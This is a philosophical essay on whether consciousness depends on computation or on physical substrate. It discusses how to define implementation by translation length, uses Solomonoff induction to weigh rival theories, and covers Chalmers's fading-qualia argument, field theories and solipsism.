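So a definition probably has to limit the translation, perhaps by its description length. A translation can make a rock match any program by running the program itself and using the rock's temperature only to count the steps, but it then contains the whole program. The rules for reading a real computer's voltages as machine code stay the same whichever program it runs. We could therefore require the translation to be much shorter than the program it is used to find. If a mind's program takes a billion bits and the translation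 through the layers under an upload takes 5,000, the upload passes and the rock fails. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) has a related condition that stops relabelled states from counting as independent outputs.

This rule is short, but "much shorter" needs a threshold, and any exact one looks as arbitrary as Porter's cut-off for orbiting probes. The rule also fails for small programs. A computer running a 100-bit program under 5,000 bits of layers is obviously running it, yet the translation is 50 times longer than the program. Nor can any algorithm find the length of the shortest translation in general. The post's author worries that a simple notion of implementation exists but isn't computable, in which case no program in Solomonoff's sum could use it as a bridge. Limiting the search time would make the rule computable but would add another arbitrary number.

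A definition of implementation that excluded every rock might still attribute too many computations to a brain. Shagrir argues that under Chalmers's account, one physical system can implement the organisation of several minds at once. The bridge has to print one experience, so it needs a rule for choosing among them. A commenter on the post suggested that the conscious computation is the one we are talking to, but this rule doesn't identify one when nobody is talking to the system.

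Most people are sure that laptops compute, which is some reason to expect that a good definition of computation exists. According to the post, Mahmoud Ghanem remarked that without one, we shouldn't believe computationalism even about computers.

### Odds that no evidence changes

As with UDASSA's weights, changing the universal machine can reverse the billion-to-one odds. On a machine whose description lengths differ from the first machine's by at most 16 bits, the physical bridge could take 216 bits and the computational one 214, which makes the computational theory four times as likely. Two letters in an ordinary text file take up 16 bits, and pengvado allowed for a gap of a few thousand bits.

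More data could correct a bad choice of machine, and cube_flipper welcomes an experiment that might provide some. Surgeons would change the electromagnetic field in someone's brain while preserving the computation, though the technology to do this is far off. cube_flipper expects the experience to change, and the post's author expects it not to.

Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, gives the best-known argument for the author's side. Suppose that replacing part of your visual system with silicon chips that do the same job would turn your experience of red into one of blue. Surgeons could install the chips as a backup, with a switch between the two systems. Each flip of the switch would change how a tomato looked to you, from red to blue or back again. You would not notice or report the change, because the rest of your brain would receive the same signals. Chalmers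 finds it very implausible that your experience of colour could change like this without your noticing, and concludes that functional organisation fully determines experience.

In *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, Schwitzgebel (2010) doesn't find it absurd that qualia could change without our noticing. If the signals from the back of the brain to the front are exactly the same, we should expect introspection to miss the change, even if it is real. A commenter defended Chalmers by pointing out that he never claimed unnoticed changes were contradictory. That is fair, but the argument then depends on trusting introspection in a scenario designed to give it nothing to detect. In the discussion of the simplicity argument, one commenter went further than Chalmers and called a change in qualia without a change in function "impossible in principle". Mogensen explains in *How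 to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that Chalmers's principle concerns the laws of nature and allows for logically possible worlds where it doesn't hold.

The surgeons' experiment has the same weakness. If they preserve the whole computation, they preserve whatever produces the person's words, so both theories predict the report "nothing changed". Even a thousand such reports would not change the odds. If the physical theory had implied even a 50% chance of a reported change each time, thirty unchanged reports would have cancelled the billion-to-one odds in its favour. If someone did say that the tomato had turned blue, the surgeons must have altered the computation. The author adds that a physical theorist could treat an unchanged report as a delusion, like a false memory.

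The physical theory also has an odd consequence for Dai's ideal reasoner. If the experience does change, the string that records it contains a switch from red to blue, which a Solomonoff inductor reading the string would use at once. But the person's brain calculates exactly as before, so their reasoning can't respond to their own evidence.

A field theorist can question whether the experiment is possible. *Consciousness Isn't Substrate-Neutral* objects that computationalists rely on an interpretation of the physical facts that field theories put in doubt. An article in Scientific American describes experiments by Durand and colleagues in which electric fields carried activity between slices of brain tissue. Reviewers found this so surprising that they made the researchers replicate it twice. The effect mostly disappeared when the gap reached 400 microns. If fields help to control which neurons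 fire, surgeons can't alter them freely and keep the computation the same.

That result would help the computationalist at least as much, because a field that affects neural firing is part of what the brain computes with. Sotala suggests that if consciousness needed causal properties of electromagnetic fields, a functionalist could define the relevant functions partly by the mathematics of fields. Perhaps only real fields could carry out those functions in practice, though a good enough simulation of a brain and its fields might still be conscious.

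Less ambitious experiments could still refute particular theories. If people reported vivid experiences while Pockett's layered pattern was missing, it would be hard to defend the pattern as the mark of consciousness. One commenter hoped that combining precise brain stimulation with people's reports would bring something close to certainty, and thought this should satisfy "consciousness engineers" if not philosophers. This method might identify which brain events go with which experiences. But wherever a physical pattern and a computation always occur together, we can't tell from the reports which of them the experience belongs to.

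### Other people's experiences

So far the argument concerns only your own experience, because that is the string you are trying to predict. Its last premise extends the result to everyone. The author describes this premise as an assumption against solipsism, the view that only one's own mind exists, and against mixed theories, such as a physical theory for oneself and a computational one for everyone else.

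In *Solomonoff's solipsism*, Doefevmil argued that Solomonoff induction is solipsistic because it gives all its weight to single sequences of states, so the probability that solipsism is false must be zero. Commenters replied that this confuses a hypothesis with its predictions. A program that combines 13.7 billion years of cosmic history with a pointer to one observer's sense organs has a small but nonzero weight. Doefevmil later restricted the argument to deterministic computing. As a commenter had pointed out, this makes no difference, because deterministic and nondeterministic machines can compute the same functions.

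The commenters are right that a world with other people in it takes fewer bits to describe than one containing only you. The laws that produce your body also produce other people's, so a program that simulated the same physics but removed everyone else would need extra instructions. *Solipsism is underrated* argues that solipsism explains consciousness more easily, while materialism better explains why our observations are so orderly. But a solipsist still has to predict that a dropped cup will fall. One commenter expected the solipsist to end up with much the same physical laws under another name, in which case Solomonoff induction wouldn't distinguish the two views.

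Even if the program's physical world contains other bodies, it does not follow that they have experiences. The program applies its bridge only at the place the pointer picks out. You could apply the same bridge to your neighbour's brain, but nothing in your data would show whether the result was right. Simplicity could favour either a bridge that works for every brain or one that works only for yours. Adding a 20-bit clause that makes a general bridge return nothing for anyone else lowers its weight by a factor of about a million, which seems to support the existence of other minds. But a bridge that exploits some peculiarity of your own brain might be 20 bits shorter than the general one and return nonsense for your neighbour, and simplicity would then favour it by the same factor.

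Commenters on *Computational functionalism probably can't explain phenomenal consciousness* disagreed about whether consciousness has any effects. One argued that if it has none, Solomonoff induction won't predict it in other people, even if you insist that you have it. Your own consciousness would be like a variable set to "true" that the rest of the model never used. Another replied that consciousness can affect what people do without being computational. On that view, the links between physics and experience are already implicit in the physics, so they add no length to the hypothesis and should be the same for everyone.

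If consciousness has effects, there is a good ordinary argument that your neighbour feels pain, because whatever makes you complain of a toothache is probably at work in them too. Solomonoff induction uses that common cause to predict what you will hear them say, but it makes the same prediction whatever the bridge would return for their brain.
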